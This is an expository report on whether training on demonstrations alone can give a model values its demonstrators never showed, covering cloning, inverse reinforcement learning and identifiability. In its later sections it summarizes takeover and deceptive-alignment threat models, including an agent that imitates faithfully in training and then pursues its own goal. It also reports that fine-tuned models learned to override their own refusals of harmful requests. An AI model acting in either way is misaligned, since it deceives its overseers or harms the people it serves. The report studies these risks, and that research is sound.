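# Can Training on Demonstrations Alone Instill Values the Demonstrators Never Displayed?

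## The question, its terms and the ways a value can be missing

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from examples of someone doing it. Roboticists use it for tasks that are hard to specify by hand, and chatbot developers use a version of it when they train a language model on well-written replies. In its simplest form, the system receives only the examples, with no score for its performance and no description of what the demonstrators were trying to achieve.

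The demonstrators had reasons for what they did, and some of those reasons may have made no difference to the recordings. A driver who would always brake for a deer shows no sign of it on a road without deer. Whether a system trained on that driver's recordings could still come to brake for deer involves two questions. The first is whether the recordings determine the missing value. A value is identifiable if unlimited data of the same kind would leave only one possible answer about it, and no amount of driving without deer does that. The second is whether the system may end up with the value even if the recordings don't determine it, because of its prior, meaning whatever it favors before it sees the recordings, from its design or from earlier training.

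### Demonstrations, policies and rewards

A demonstration is a recorded example of what someone did or wrote in a given situation. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write it as a pair $(s, a)$, where $s$ is the state the expert was in and $a$ is the action the expert took. They point out that the learner gets only the chosen action. At a crossroads, the record shows that the driver turned right, but not whether the driver was certain or nearly turned left. This omission matters here because the action an expert almost took would often have revealed a competing value.

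The learner acquires a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$. The most direct way to get one is behavioral cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's recorded actions. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) treats this as ordinary supervised learning, in which the state is the input, the recorded action is the correct output, and training adjusts the policy to minimize the average difference between its actions and the expert's.

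Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, is behavioral cloning applied to an already trained language model, using example responses. The situation is now a prompt $x$ and the action a written response $y$. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, give the quantity that training minimizes as

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

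an average over $N$ examples, where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the prompt and response of example number $i$ and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The penalty is zero when the model gives the recorded response a probability of one, and it grows as that probability falls. SFT uses the data as model answers for the system to reproduce, and no term in the formula concerns why an answer was a good one.

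Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer why demonstrators act as they do. It uses their observed behavior to infer a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes or actions that they are assumed to be trying to maximize. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines the reward function $R$ as assigning a number to each combination of a state, an action and the state that follows. The demonstrator wants the total over time, $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, to be large, where the discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. To infer rewards from behavior, IRL needs a behavioral model, which is an assumption about how people's actions follow from their rewards, such as that they always choose the best option or that they usually do but sometimes make mistakes. An engineer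 can then use the inferred reward function to compute a new policy for circumstances the demonstrators never met.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the old problem that several reward functions can lead to the same best policy, so demonstrations alone do not identify the reward. As Skalse and Abate observe, someone who only wants a good imitation can accept a wrong reward function if it produces the right behavior. But a person asking about a missing value wants to know what the demonstrator cares about, and a wrong reward function doesn't tell them that.

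Cloning, like IRL, may yield values and not only habits. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, gave a reason to think so in a comment on esweet's *Curiosity about Aligning Values* (2021). People plan in order to get things they want, so a network that imitates them closely enough will probably have to do some planning of its own, in the service of some values of its own. Those values would have to agree with the human ones in typical cases but could differ a great deal in extreme ones. This is a plausibility argument with no experiment behind it. If it is right, a cloned policy may well contain values, but they are not guaranteed to be the demonstrators'.

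### Value, displayed, instill

In this report, a value is a lasting disposition to give some consideration weight across situations. Moods don't count because they pass, and a clerk who is truthful only about shoe sizes has a habit rather than a value because the disposition covers only one subject. The psychologist Schwartz (2022), whose theory of basic human values is widely used, also distinguishes values from the norms and attitudes that apply to particular actions or objects.

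The definition includes "weight" because values can conflict. Almost everything a person does bears on more than one value, and Schwartz holds that the trade-off between them guides the act. An honest person can keep quiet about a surprise party and still be honest. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) applies this idea in its method for listing a language model's values. Its instructions for writing a definition forbid softeners such as "appropriately" or "balanced", since a definition should state what a value favors and leave the limits on it to other values. In the theory, a value becomes one part of the reward function, with a number for its weight. Schwartz also holds that values are bound up with feeling. The definition above omits feeling so that it can apply to a machine without settling whether the machine feels anything.

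A value is displayed if the demonstrators would have made at least one recorded choice visibly differently without it. A shop clerk, for example, might care about both honesty and money. In thousands of recorded sales, the clerk always answered customers' questions about the goods truthfully, and the truth was always the most profitable answer, either because the coat really was waterproof or because a customer who caught a lie would have taken future business elsewhere. The clerk would have given the same answers with either motive alone, so the records display neither honesty nor greed. We can conclude only that the clerk had some motive that favored those answers.

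The example goes back to Kant's *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, in which a prudent tradesman keeps one fixed price for everyone, so that a child can buy from him as safely as an adult. Kant concludes that this honest service doesn't prove the tradesman has honest principles, because his own advantage required it. Questioning him would not settle the matter, on Kant's view, because people cannot be certain of their own motives either.

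Velleman, a philosopher writing on Kant, compares two shopkeepers who both give correct change. One does so to attract customers, while the other would rather shortchange them and refrains only because it is forbidden. The second shopkeeper's correct change displays a value, since without his scruple the customers would have received less. But someone who sees only the coins handed over, and does not know about the temptation, cannot tell the two men apart. Display is therefore a weaker condition than identifiability, because a value can shape the record without being recoverable from it.

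In the definition, "visibly" means that a reader of the records must be able to find the difference. "Recorded" matters too, because the clerk may have been exceptionally honest on a day when nobody was keeping records.

To instill a value is to train a system to act on it in new situations, including ones where doing so means giving something up. The situations must be new because a system that repeats a demonstrator's recorded answers has shown only that it can repeat them. Some must involve a sacrifice because even a greedy system would be honest when honesty benefits it. The system must also act on the value, since it could endorse honesty without being honest. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) measures this gap between endorsing a value and acting on it. For a given scenario, a model first rates whether advice to the user should encourage each of Schwartz's ten values.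 Separately, it writes the advice, once directly and once after four steps of written reasoning, and the researchers check whether the advice reflects the values it stated.

Kant argued that "imitation finds no place at all in morality" because we must already have a moral principle to judge whether an example is a good one. His claim is about where moral authority comes from, so we can't use it to predict what a machine will do after training on examples. But it does apply to whoever picks the demonstrators, because they need a standard that the demonstrations cannot supply.

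### Four ways for a value to be missing

The clerk's honesty is missing from the records because nothing ever tested it. Training succeeds in this case if the system tells the truth the first time the truth would lose a sale. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built an experiment with the same structure in *Deep Value Benchmark*. They showed a language model 5, 20 or 40 choices that a fictional user had made between pairs of AI tools. The preferred tool always combined one value with one surface feature, such as avoiding harm with formal language, and the rejected tool combined a rival value with the opposite feature. They then swapped the features between the two values and had the model predict the user's next choice.

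Nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, chose the option that reflected the deeper value 30 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The number of examples made almost no difference. Explicitly telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the figure to 33 percent. The models did well when told which value each option embodied, so they seem to have trouble inferring the value behind a pattern of choices.

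This result is limited evidence because the examples sat in the prompt and changed nothing in the model, the models are now old, and each was predicting someone else's choice rather than making its own. The value also wasn't strictly the correct answer, as Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge, because the examples supported both readings equally. The 30 percent is informative for the same reason. If only the examples had mattered, the models should have split about evenly. They favored the surface feature, so that tendency must have come from something other than the examples.

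A value can also be missing because the people who held it neglected it or acted against it. Suppose the clerk believes customers ought to hear about the cheaper shop next door, but never mentions it and regrets this on the way home. In *Time Machine Experiments*, a study of how people judge the morals of the past, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) ask separately how much people value being kind and honest and how well they live up to their own values. Standard theory has trouble with the gap between what people value and what they do. Skalse and Abate note that people make mistakes, work with limited information and discount the future in ways that the usual formulas do not capture, so an inference that treats every act as a sincere attempt at the best outcome will misread them.

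Success now means doing what the demonstrators would have done had they lived up to the value, so the system has to depart from the demonstrations. But a clerk who feels bad about saying nothing leaves the same sales records as one who doesn't care.

In other cases the value does affect the data, but only through statistical traces that no reader can see, such as slight shifts in word choice. A researcher could test for this by training one system on an honest clerk's records and another on a dishonest clerk's, chosen so that no examiner can tell the two sets apart. If the system trained on the honest clerk's records then behaves more honestly, the records transmitted the value.

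Finally, the demonstrators may not have held the value. The clearest examples come from language models trained only on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained from scratch on writing from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a small version with 107 million parameters produced the hostile stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger one, with 349 million, imitated a demographic survey and invented the statistics, giving one province 700,000 foreign Jews and, three lines away, 82,000 Jews in total. The prompt had named the topic, so these outputs show only that a prompt can elicit such material. Given the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote an innocuous birth notice. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) likewise reports that a classical Chinese model reproduces its sources' views on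 gender, ethnicity and social rank.

Such models are uncertain evidence of what the writers valued. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well language models can speak for a particular time and place, cautions that the written record is a biased sample of what people did, and that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds behind them. People still readily infer past values from these models. Yakura and colleagues had 121 participants predict the moral verdicts of Talkie, a model trained on English text from before 1931, on matters such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household. Afterwards, the participants' average rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. In a comparison group that worked with a modern model, it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. The researchers say that talking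 to such a model does not establish what people of the period believed.

When the demonstrators lacked the value, a system cannot be judged by how faithfully it imitates them. Someone else has to specify the value, and the system succeeds if it acts on that value where its demonstrators would not have. It might conceivably do this by extending a principle they did hold. Writers who demand fair treatment for their own group, for example, supply a principle that can be applied to everyone. The system might also learn the value from a minority of demonstrators. A century of books includes dissenters, and a few of them may clearly express a value that most of the writers lacked, so that the value is rare in the data rather than missing from it.

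### Two readings of "alone"

"Training on demonstrations alone" can mean two different things. On the strict reading, the learner has no earlier training and sees only demonstrations. Its prior then comes entirely from its design, such as which patterns its network learns most easily. Much of the theory of imitation is about this kind of learner.

The strict reading is hard to satisfy at the scale of language models, and models trained on historical text come closest. If every sentence in a library counts as a demonstration of how someone wrote, a model trained from scratch on that library has learned only from demonstrations. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on about 54 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English published between 1700 and 1913. Ordinary fine-tuning would have brought in modern replies, and modern attitudes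 with them, so the researchers built the example responses from pre-1913 documents. A program discarded any response containing a word it could not trace to the source passage or to a short list of function words. One version of the model learned from 1,000 of these examples and another from 287,860.

Even this falls a little short, because a modern model, Claude Opus, wrote the questions for the set of 1,000, and modern models also judged which examples were good enough to keep. Talkie is further off because its training included more than demonstrations. In the developers' notes, *talkie 13b*, talkie-lm reports that the chat version learned first from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, and then from reinforcement learning with a language model as the judge, which is a different kind of signal from a demonstration. Later information can also leak into a collection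 of old text. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie correctly names the American president of 1936, despite a cutoff at the end of 1930.

Strictness also makes models less capable. TypewriterLM scores 43.3 percent on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science, while Qwen3-4B, a smaller model trained on modern text, scores 77.4 percent. When a model like TypewriterLM fails to act on some value, the reason may simply be poor comprehension of the situation.

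"Alone" ordinarily means that demonstrations are the only signal given to a model that has already trained on a vast amount of human text. This describes SFT, which, as Jiang and colleagues note, uses expert examples without any explicit reward. The word therefore excludes human ratings and the reinforcement learning that often follows SFT, but not what the model learned beforehand. That earlier learning changes what the clerk's records can do. A learner that starts from nothing has never seen a case in which honesty required a sacrifice, and the sales records will not provide one. A pretrained language model has read many such cases in novels, sermons and court reports, so this kind of honesty is missing from its demonstrations but not from its earlier training.

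## What copying behavior settles and what it leaves open

What a cloner can learn from the clerk's sales records, where the truth always paid, depends on how training scores it. For tasks with several steps, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, write cloning as the search for

$$\hat{\pi}=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}-\log \pi\big(a_h^{(i)}\mid s_h^{(i)}\big).$$

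There are $n$ recordings of $H$ steps each, $\Pi$ is the set of policies the learner can represent, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the policy in $\Pi$ that makes the recorded actions most probable. This is the SFT formula with a second sum over the steps. It includes only states that a demonstrator reached, so a policy's score doesn't depend on what it would do in any other state.

### The underdetermination argument

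1. Training scores the learner only on recorded situations.
2. A learner with an undisplayed value and a learner without it can assign the same probabilities to actions in all of those situations, and so get the same score.
3. So the demonstrations do not favor either learner.

If the trained system has the value, something other than the demonstrations determined that. This doesn't mean the system will lack the value, because "truthful only when it's profitable" goes just as far beyond the sales records as "truthful always" does. Anyone who predicts a greedy system also needs a reason from outside the records.

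The claim that training scores only recorded situations needs two qualifications. First, developers often add other terms to the training objective. Jiang and colleagues give a general objective that includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Such a penalty could preserve honesty the model already had, but it carries no information about the clerk, so it belongs with the prior. Second, and more importantly, training changes behavior in situations it never scores, because the same parameters produce the system's behavior everywhere. Training will therefore influence what the system does when a lie would be advantageous.

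The tie between the two learners must be exact, because the formula compares probabilities, and differences too slight for any reader to notice can change the result. If honest clerks choose their words a little differently, a learner that reproduces the difference will score better, though reproducing an honest person's phrasing is not the same as being honest. Both learners must also be in $\Pi$. If a learner can draw only straight lines, two points determine its line. Similarly, a network too limited to represent "truthful only when it pays" could not learn that policy, so the network's design would determine which of the two it learned. Large networks can represent both policies.

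The step from equal scores to "the demonstrations do not favor either" follows from Bayes' rule. For two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ and recordings $D$,

$$\frac{P(\pi_1\mid D)}{P(\pi_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid \pi_1)}{P(D\mid \pi_2)}\times\frac{P(\pi_1)}{P(\pi_2)}.$$

Equal scores make the first fraction on the right equal to 1, and the odds after training are the odds before it.

This holds for two learners that match on everything recorded. Demonstrations can still make a value more likely without displaying it, but only if the learner already links it with a value they do display. Suppose that before training a learner has a 40 percent chance of ending up both kind and honest, a 40 percent chance of ending up neither, and a 10 percent chance of each mixed combination. The recordings show kindness plainly and never test honesty. They rule out the two unkind outcomes, which raises the probability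 of honesty from 50 percent to 80 percent. The odds between the two kind outcomes remain four to one in favor of honesty, as they were before training.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general form of this problem in 1955, using an invented color word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well but imply different colors for the first emerald dug up after that date. Examining more emeralds before then doesn't show which description is right. For the same reason, going from 5 examples to 40 could not have resolved the ambiguity in the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, where every example paired the same value with the same surface feature.

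Goodman argued that "grue" isn't rigged just because its definition mentions a date. He added a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so to that person "green" would seem rigged. Goodman concluded that we are entitled to prefer "green" because people have long used it to make successful predictions. That history is separate from the observations of emeralds, and a machine's counterpart to it is its prior.

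Unlike the emerald collector, a developer can record a sale where honesty cost the clerk money. That sale displays the value, but it leaves open what the clerk would do if the cost were ten times higher.

### When the copy is imperfect

So far the learner has matched the demonstrators perfectly on the record. Real cloners make mistakes, and a mistake can put the system in a situation that nobody recorded, where it is likelier to make another. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting bound on the damage grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as

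$$J(\hat{\pi})\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon.$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is how often the cloner errs in states the expert visits. With $T=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the bound on the extra cost is 100, but the total cost can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound rules nothing out.

On some tasks, the cloner does as badly as the bound allows. Ross and colleagues cite an example from the earlier paper in which the cloner's total cost is $(1-\epsilon T)J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$, which at these values is the full 100. They also cite a milder example in which a mistake persists until a second mistake cancels it. There the formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps, compared with one if mistakes didn't compound.

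The same paper introduced an algorithm called DAgger to deal with this. The learner first trains on the expert's recordings and then acts on its own. The expert labels each state the learner reached with the right action, and the learner retrains on the full dataset with these labels added. The extra loss is then of order $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in states the learner itself reaches and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover at once, $u$ is about 1 and so is the bound. But $u$ can be as large as $T$ if a single error can ruin the whole task, which brings the bound back to 100.

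These results hold for any cost function in the allowed range, including one that penalizes every lie. So a cloner with a low enough error rate will be nearly as truthful as the clerk, whatever it has learned to care about, provided it works in the clerk's shop with the clerk's customers. The guarantee doesn't extend to a different shop where lying is profitable, because both sides of the inequality refer to the same task.

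Asking the expert for labels can limit errors and also reveal values that the demonstrations didn't show. Suppose the learner misquotes a price in the shop's favor and the customer accepts it. The clerk, who is the expert here, now has to say what to do next, and correcting the price would cost the shop money. If the clerk says to correct it, the label displays an honesty that no ordinary sale did. But this happens only in situations that the learner gets into by mistake.

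Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that plain cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty from compounding errors if it minimizes the logarithmic loss above. Summed over a recording, that loss measures how probable the whole recording is, so minimizing it controls entire sequences of actions. The error bound grows in proportion to the length of the task if the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and the learner can represent the expert's policy and uses one set of parameters for every step. If the total reward also has a fixed range, the bound doesn't grow with length. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game were consistent with this.

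The result depends on its assumptions. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggests that a learner's inability to represent the expert's policy may be a more basic cause of growing errors than a shortage of recordings. Imperfect experts are another difficulty, since a demonstrator with a 5 percent chance of slipping at each of 100 steps produces a flawless recording only about once in 170 attempts. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of recordings needed to match what such a demonstrator would have done without the slips can grow exponentially with the task's length, while a learner that can ask the demonstrator about the states the learner itself reaches needs far fewer. Their main results assume that the learner knows how the slips occur, which means someone has already decided which actions were mistakes.

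For machines with continuous controls, such as robot arms, underdetermination can itself make errors compound. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct two possible worlds with different physics and different experts, and give the learner too little data to tell which one it is in. Each expert's steering stabilizes its own world but destabilizes the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds but would imitate the expert poorly. A learner that follows the demonstrations closely therefore destabilizes one of the two worlds, where its small errors grow exponentially. The proof covers smooth policies without elaborate randomness, whatever algorithm produced them, including IRL without further interaction. Committing to several actions at a time can avoid the problem, as can sufficiently varied demonstrations.

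### Copying the wrong reason

A cloner can also learn the wrong reason for an action when the recordings contain some evidence of the right one. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One network's input includes the view through the windshield and the dashboard, while the other's includes only the windshield view. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, so the network with the dashboard in its input learns to brake when the light is on. Both networks have low training error, but only the one without the dashboard drives well on the road.

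They reproduced the effect in standard test environments by adding the expert's previous action to the learner's input. In the video game Pong, the learner with this extra input predicted unseen expert moves better but played worse. They also cite earlier driving experiments by other researchers, in which a network given the car's recent path predicted the expert better but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

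In most frames where the driver is braking, the driver was already braking a moment before, so the light is an excellent predictor. It fails only in the frames where the driver has just pressed the brake and the light is still off. These frames are so few that getting them wrong barely affects the score. The clerk's records are worse, because they include no sale in which being truthful and making a profit required different actions.

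De Haan and colleagues' remedy requires information beyond the recordings. They train one network to represent a policy for each subset of the $n$ inputs, $2^n$ in all. To find the right subset, they either ask the expert about states where these policies disagree or run the policies and compare their rewards.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, still call this family of failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They describe a case that more data cannot fix. A small add-on module learns from a human operator's interventions to correct the large fixed model that runs a robot. The module's target is the human's action minus the large model's action. If the module also receives the large model's action as an input, it can cancel that action, which leaves it trying to learn the human's whole behavior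 from a few examples. They prove that this is an exact solution of the training problem. When they removed the input, two hours of human data raised success at a socket-insertion task from 10.0 to 53.3 percent.

### What no human has done

Recordings leave open how a system that imitates people will act in situations they don't cover, but Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that it is very unlikely to be catastrophic. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would then accept human extinction. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person and easy to tell apart from one. An advanced imitator will probably imitate well, so it probably won't do this.

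Cohen and Hutter restate and answer six objections from other writers. Several describe a goal-directed process that arises inside the system because it is useful for prediction, and then takes over. In a version they draw from Eliezer Yudkowsky, predicting well requires deciding what to attend to. Those decisions serve a goal, and control over the world would help with almost any goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a process has only ever affected a computation that ends when the system outputs its prediction. The simplest account of its own effects ends there too, so it would have no reason to plan for the world outside. Another version starts from the fact that a system that predicts human planners must itself be able to plan. They answer that the system uses its plans only to predict what some person would do, and nothing in the system carries them out.

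Cohen and Hutter attribute to David Krueger an objection close to the underdetermination argument. "Achieve X" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X the way a human would", and in some contexts the recorded actions may fit both. A system that learned the simpler idea might pursue X by any means, including by seizing control. Cohen and Hutter respond that the learner has to account for all its data, and that a model in which people act like people in most contexts and like perfect optimizers in a few is more complicated than one in which they always act like people.

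The hardest objection to dismiss comes from work on deceptive alignment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which originally concerned a different kind of training. In this scenario, the system contains an agent with its own goal. The agent imitates people faithfully during training so that training won't change it, then pursues its goal afterwards. By construction, it scores as well as a sincere imitator. Cohen and Hutter reply that such an agent needs beliefs about itself and a lasting outside world, and that imitation gives it no reason to form them. They add that its only useful contribution during training is to pass the imitation along, which "a rock could do", so training should gradually remove the agent or find a better use for its parameters. They concede that this last argument is not conclusive.

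These replies are plausible, but they are claims about the prior, meaning which of several equally accurate systems training tends to produce. The main argument also requires the system to imitate well in situations no human has faced, such as having far more power than any person has had, and there are no recordings of these to train or check it on. The argument is more convincing for situations that resemble ordinary human life.

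The same reasoning applies to unprecedented goodness. A system more scrupulous than anyone who ever lived would also be easy to tell apart from a human, so a better imitator would be less likely to be that scrupulous. But even though the clerk's honesty was never tested, a perfect imitator of the clerk would tell the truth when it meant losing a sale, because the clerk would have. If imitation does extend past the record, it carries over only values that people held, including ones they never had occasion to show.

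Reliability is a partial exception. Suppose people tell the truth 90 percent of the time when tempted to lie, and face 100 separate temptations. The chance that someone is truthful every time is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. An imitator that picks its actions at random, with the same probabilities as people, has the same chance. If the developers set it to always take the most probable action, it tells the truth all 100 times, even if no demonstrator was that reliable. The same setting would make it lie every time in situations where most people lie.

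### Fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Experiments can also test how far imitation generalizes beyond its examples. Researchers have mostly done this by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model writes its own answers and training reinforces those that score well. An influential 2025 comparison by Chu and colleagues gave rise to the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". According to *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026), SFT lowered performance outside the training distribution by 8 to 80 percent in that comparison, while RL raised it by 3 to 61 percent.

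Newer experiments suggest that the slogan largely reflects how people ran SFT. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, they saw the familiar weak results in other subjects. When they continued for eight passes, performance on several tests fell and then recovered to above its starting level. On graduate-level science questions, the model's score rose from 44.1 to 63.3 percent. Training on a simple arithmetic game called Countdown, which contains no science, still raised that score to 53.0 percent. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or nothing from the same mathematics data and kept producing long answers, apparently because it had learned the length of the reasoning without the method.

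The amount of data matters too. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that RL usually trains on many attempts at each problem, while SFT trains on one solution. In their experiments, RL on mathematics raised a smaller Qwen model's average on general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one correct solution per problem did worse. SFT did about as well as RL when given the same number of attempts, about 138,000, including wrong ones. SFT on the best mixture of data beat RL, but 90 percent of that mixture came from a model already trained with RL, so the result doesn't show that imitation could have replaced RL.

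All these tests measure skill. Checking your work helps in chemistry as well as in arithmetic, and the arithmetic examples show the model how to do it. The clerk's records contain no similar examples of staying honest when honesty has a downside, so better generalization from SFT is only weak evidence that the clerk's honesty would carry over to those situations.

The underdetermination argument also applies to RL. A reward for correct answers scores only the situations that come up in training, and in the clerk's shop it would leave the same tie. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that RL-trained language agents learn to call tools in response to irrelevant cues, much as the driving network learned to brake for the light. RL can settle a value if the reward tests it, but the model has to act on the value at least occasionally for there to be anything to reward. *What Should SFT Learn?* (Gu,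 Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the advantage of demonstrations as being able to introduce behavior that a model would rarely produce by itself. The risk is that imitating someone else's examples disrupts what the model already did well.

Ren and colleagues observed a disruption of that kind. After training on the mathematics problems with long reasoning, their models complied with harmful requests much more often. They would begin with a warning, justify answering with phrases such as "for educational purposes", and then answer. Such rationalizing appeared in 67.3 percent of responses, against 6.3 percent before training. Training on the same problems and solutions without the long reasoning raised the rate to 31.0 percent and did much less damage to safety. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to persist through obstacles and came to treat their own refusals as another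 obstacle. Because the training data consisted of mathematics, a model's training score did not fall when it stopped refusing harmful requests.

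## What behavior reveals about the demonstrator's reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the same sales records as cloning, but it tries to infer what the clerk wanted instead of just reproducing the clerk's answers. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to a survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they meant it for modeling how people and animals learn and for giving an artificial agent a reward to pursue. They also thought that a reward function often describes behavior far more compactly than a policy does. The clerk's policy needs an entry for every question a customer might ask, whereas the reward function "honesty counts for 2 and profit for 1" is one line and also covers questions nobody has asked yet. If only one reward function fit the records,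 IRL would be a good way to find a value that the demonstrations don't display.

Usually they support a great many, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition that a reward function must meet for the observed policy $\pi$ to be the best one. For rewards that depend only on the state, it is

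$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, $P_\pi$ is the table of probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, $P_a$ is the same table for someone who always takes action $a$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the demonstrator's expected total discounted reward from each state. So the condition holds when no other action leads, on average, to a better next state than the demonstrator's action does.

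A whole region of rewards satisfies a list of inequalities like this. If $R$ satisfies them, so does $10R$. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but the answer depends partly on the selection rule, just as a cloner's prior decides between policies with equal scores.

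### Harmless ambiguity and the other kind

Amin and Singh separate two sources of the problem and call the first representational. For example, subtracting 1 from each of the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states and dividing the results by 3 gives (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). This changes only the scale on which reward is measured, so both lists lead to the same best behavior in every possible environment.

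Experimental ambiguity is more serious. It arises when two rewards would lead to different behavior in some environments, but not in the one the observer watched. For example, an honest clerk and a greedy clerk may act alike in a shop where lying is unprofitable. The observer can tell them apart by watching them in more environments, such as a shop where lying is profitable. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely choose how actions lead to outcomes can remove this ambiguity with a small, logarithmic number of experiments.

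No experiment can rule out the zero reward, however, because an indifferent agent may do anything, including what a caring agent would do. Amin and Singh count this among the representational cases and don't require an algorithm to identify a demonstrator who is indifferent to everything. That seems reasonable, but it shows how little an observer can conclude from assuming that the demonstrator chooses perfectly. A learner with a fixed set of recordings also can't use the remedy for experimental ambiguity, and anyone asking about a value that the recordings don't display is in the same position.

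### What a demonstrator's lapses reveal

People don't always choose the option they value most, and an observer can learn from the exceptions. Suppose a clerk can tell the truth, evade the question or lie. If the clerk always tells the truth, the observer learns that the clerk prefers truth to the other two, but not whether the clerk prefers evading to lying. If the clerk usually tells the truth, occasionally evades and lies even less often, the observer can infer the full ranking, provided that the clerk chooses worse options less often.

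Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much such a demonstrator reveals. They assume that the demonstrator maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\big[R(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big].$$

The second term, known as entropy regularization, is a bonus for unpredictability with weight $\lambda>0$. The bonus is larger for rarer actions, so the demonstrator takes every available action at least occasionally.

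Let $T(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and let $V(s)$ be the most the demonstrator can expect from state $s$ onward, bonus included. An action is then worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)V(s').$$

The best policy turns these worths into probabilities by a rule called softmax:

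$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\lambda}},\qquad V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\lambda}.$$

By the second equation, the denominator of the first is $e^{V(s)/\lambda}$. Taking logarithms therefore gives $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Substituting the definition of $Q$ and solving for the reward gives

$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)V(s').$$

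With unlimited records of every state, an observer can measure $\pi$ and $T$. Cao and colleagues also assume that the observer knows $\lambda$ and $\gamma$. The only remaining unknown is $V$, which describes how good the demonstrator finds each situation. Their main theorem is that the policy does not constrain $V$ at all. Substituting any function $v$ for $V$ in the formula gives a reward that produces exactly the observed policy.

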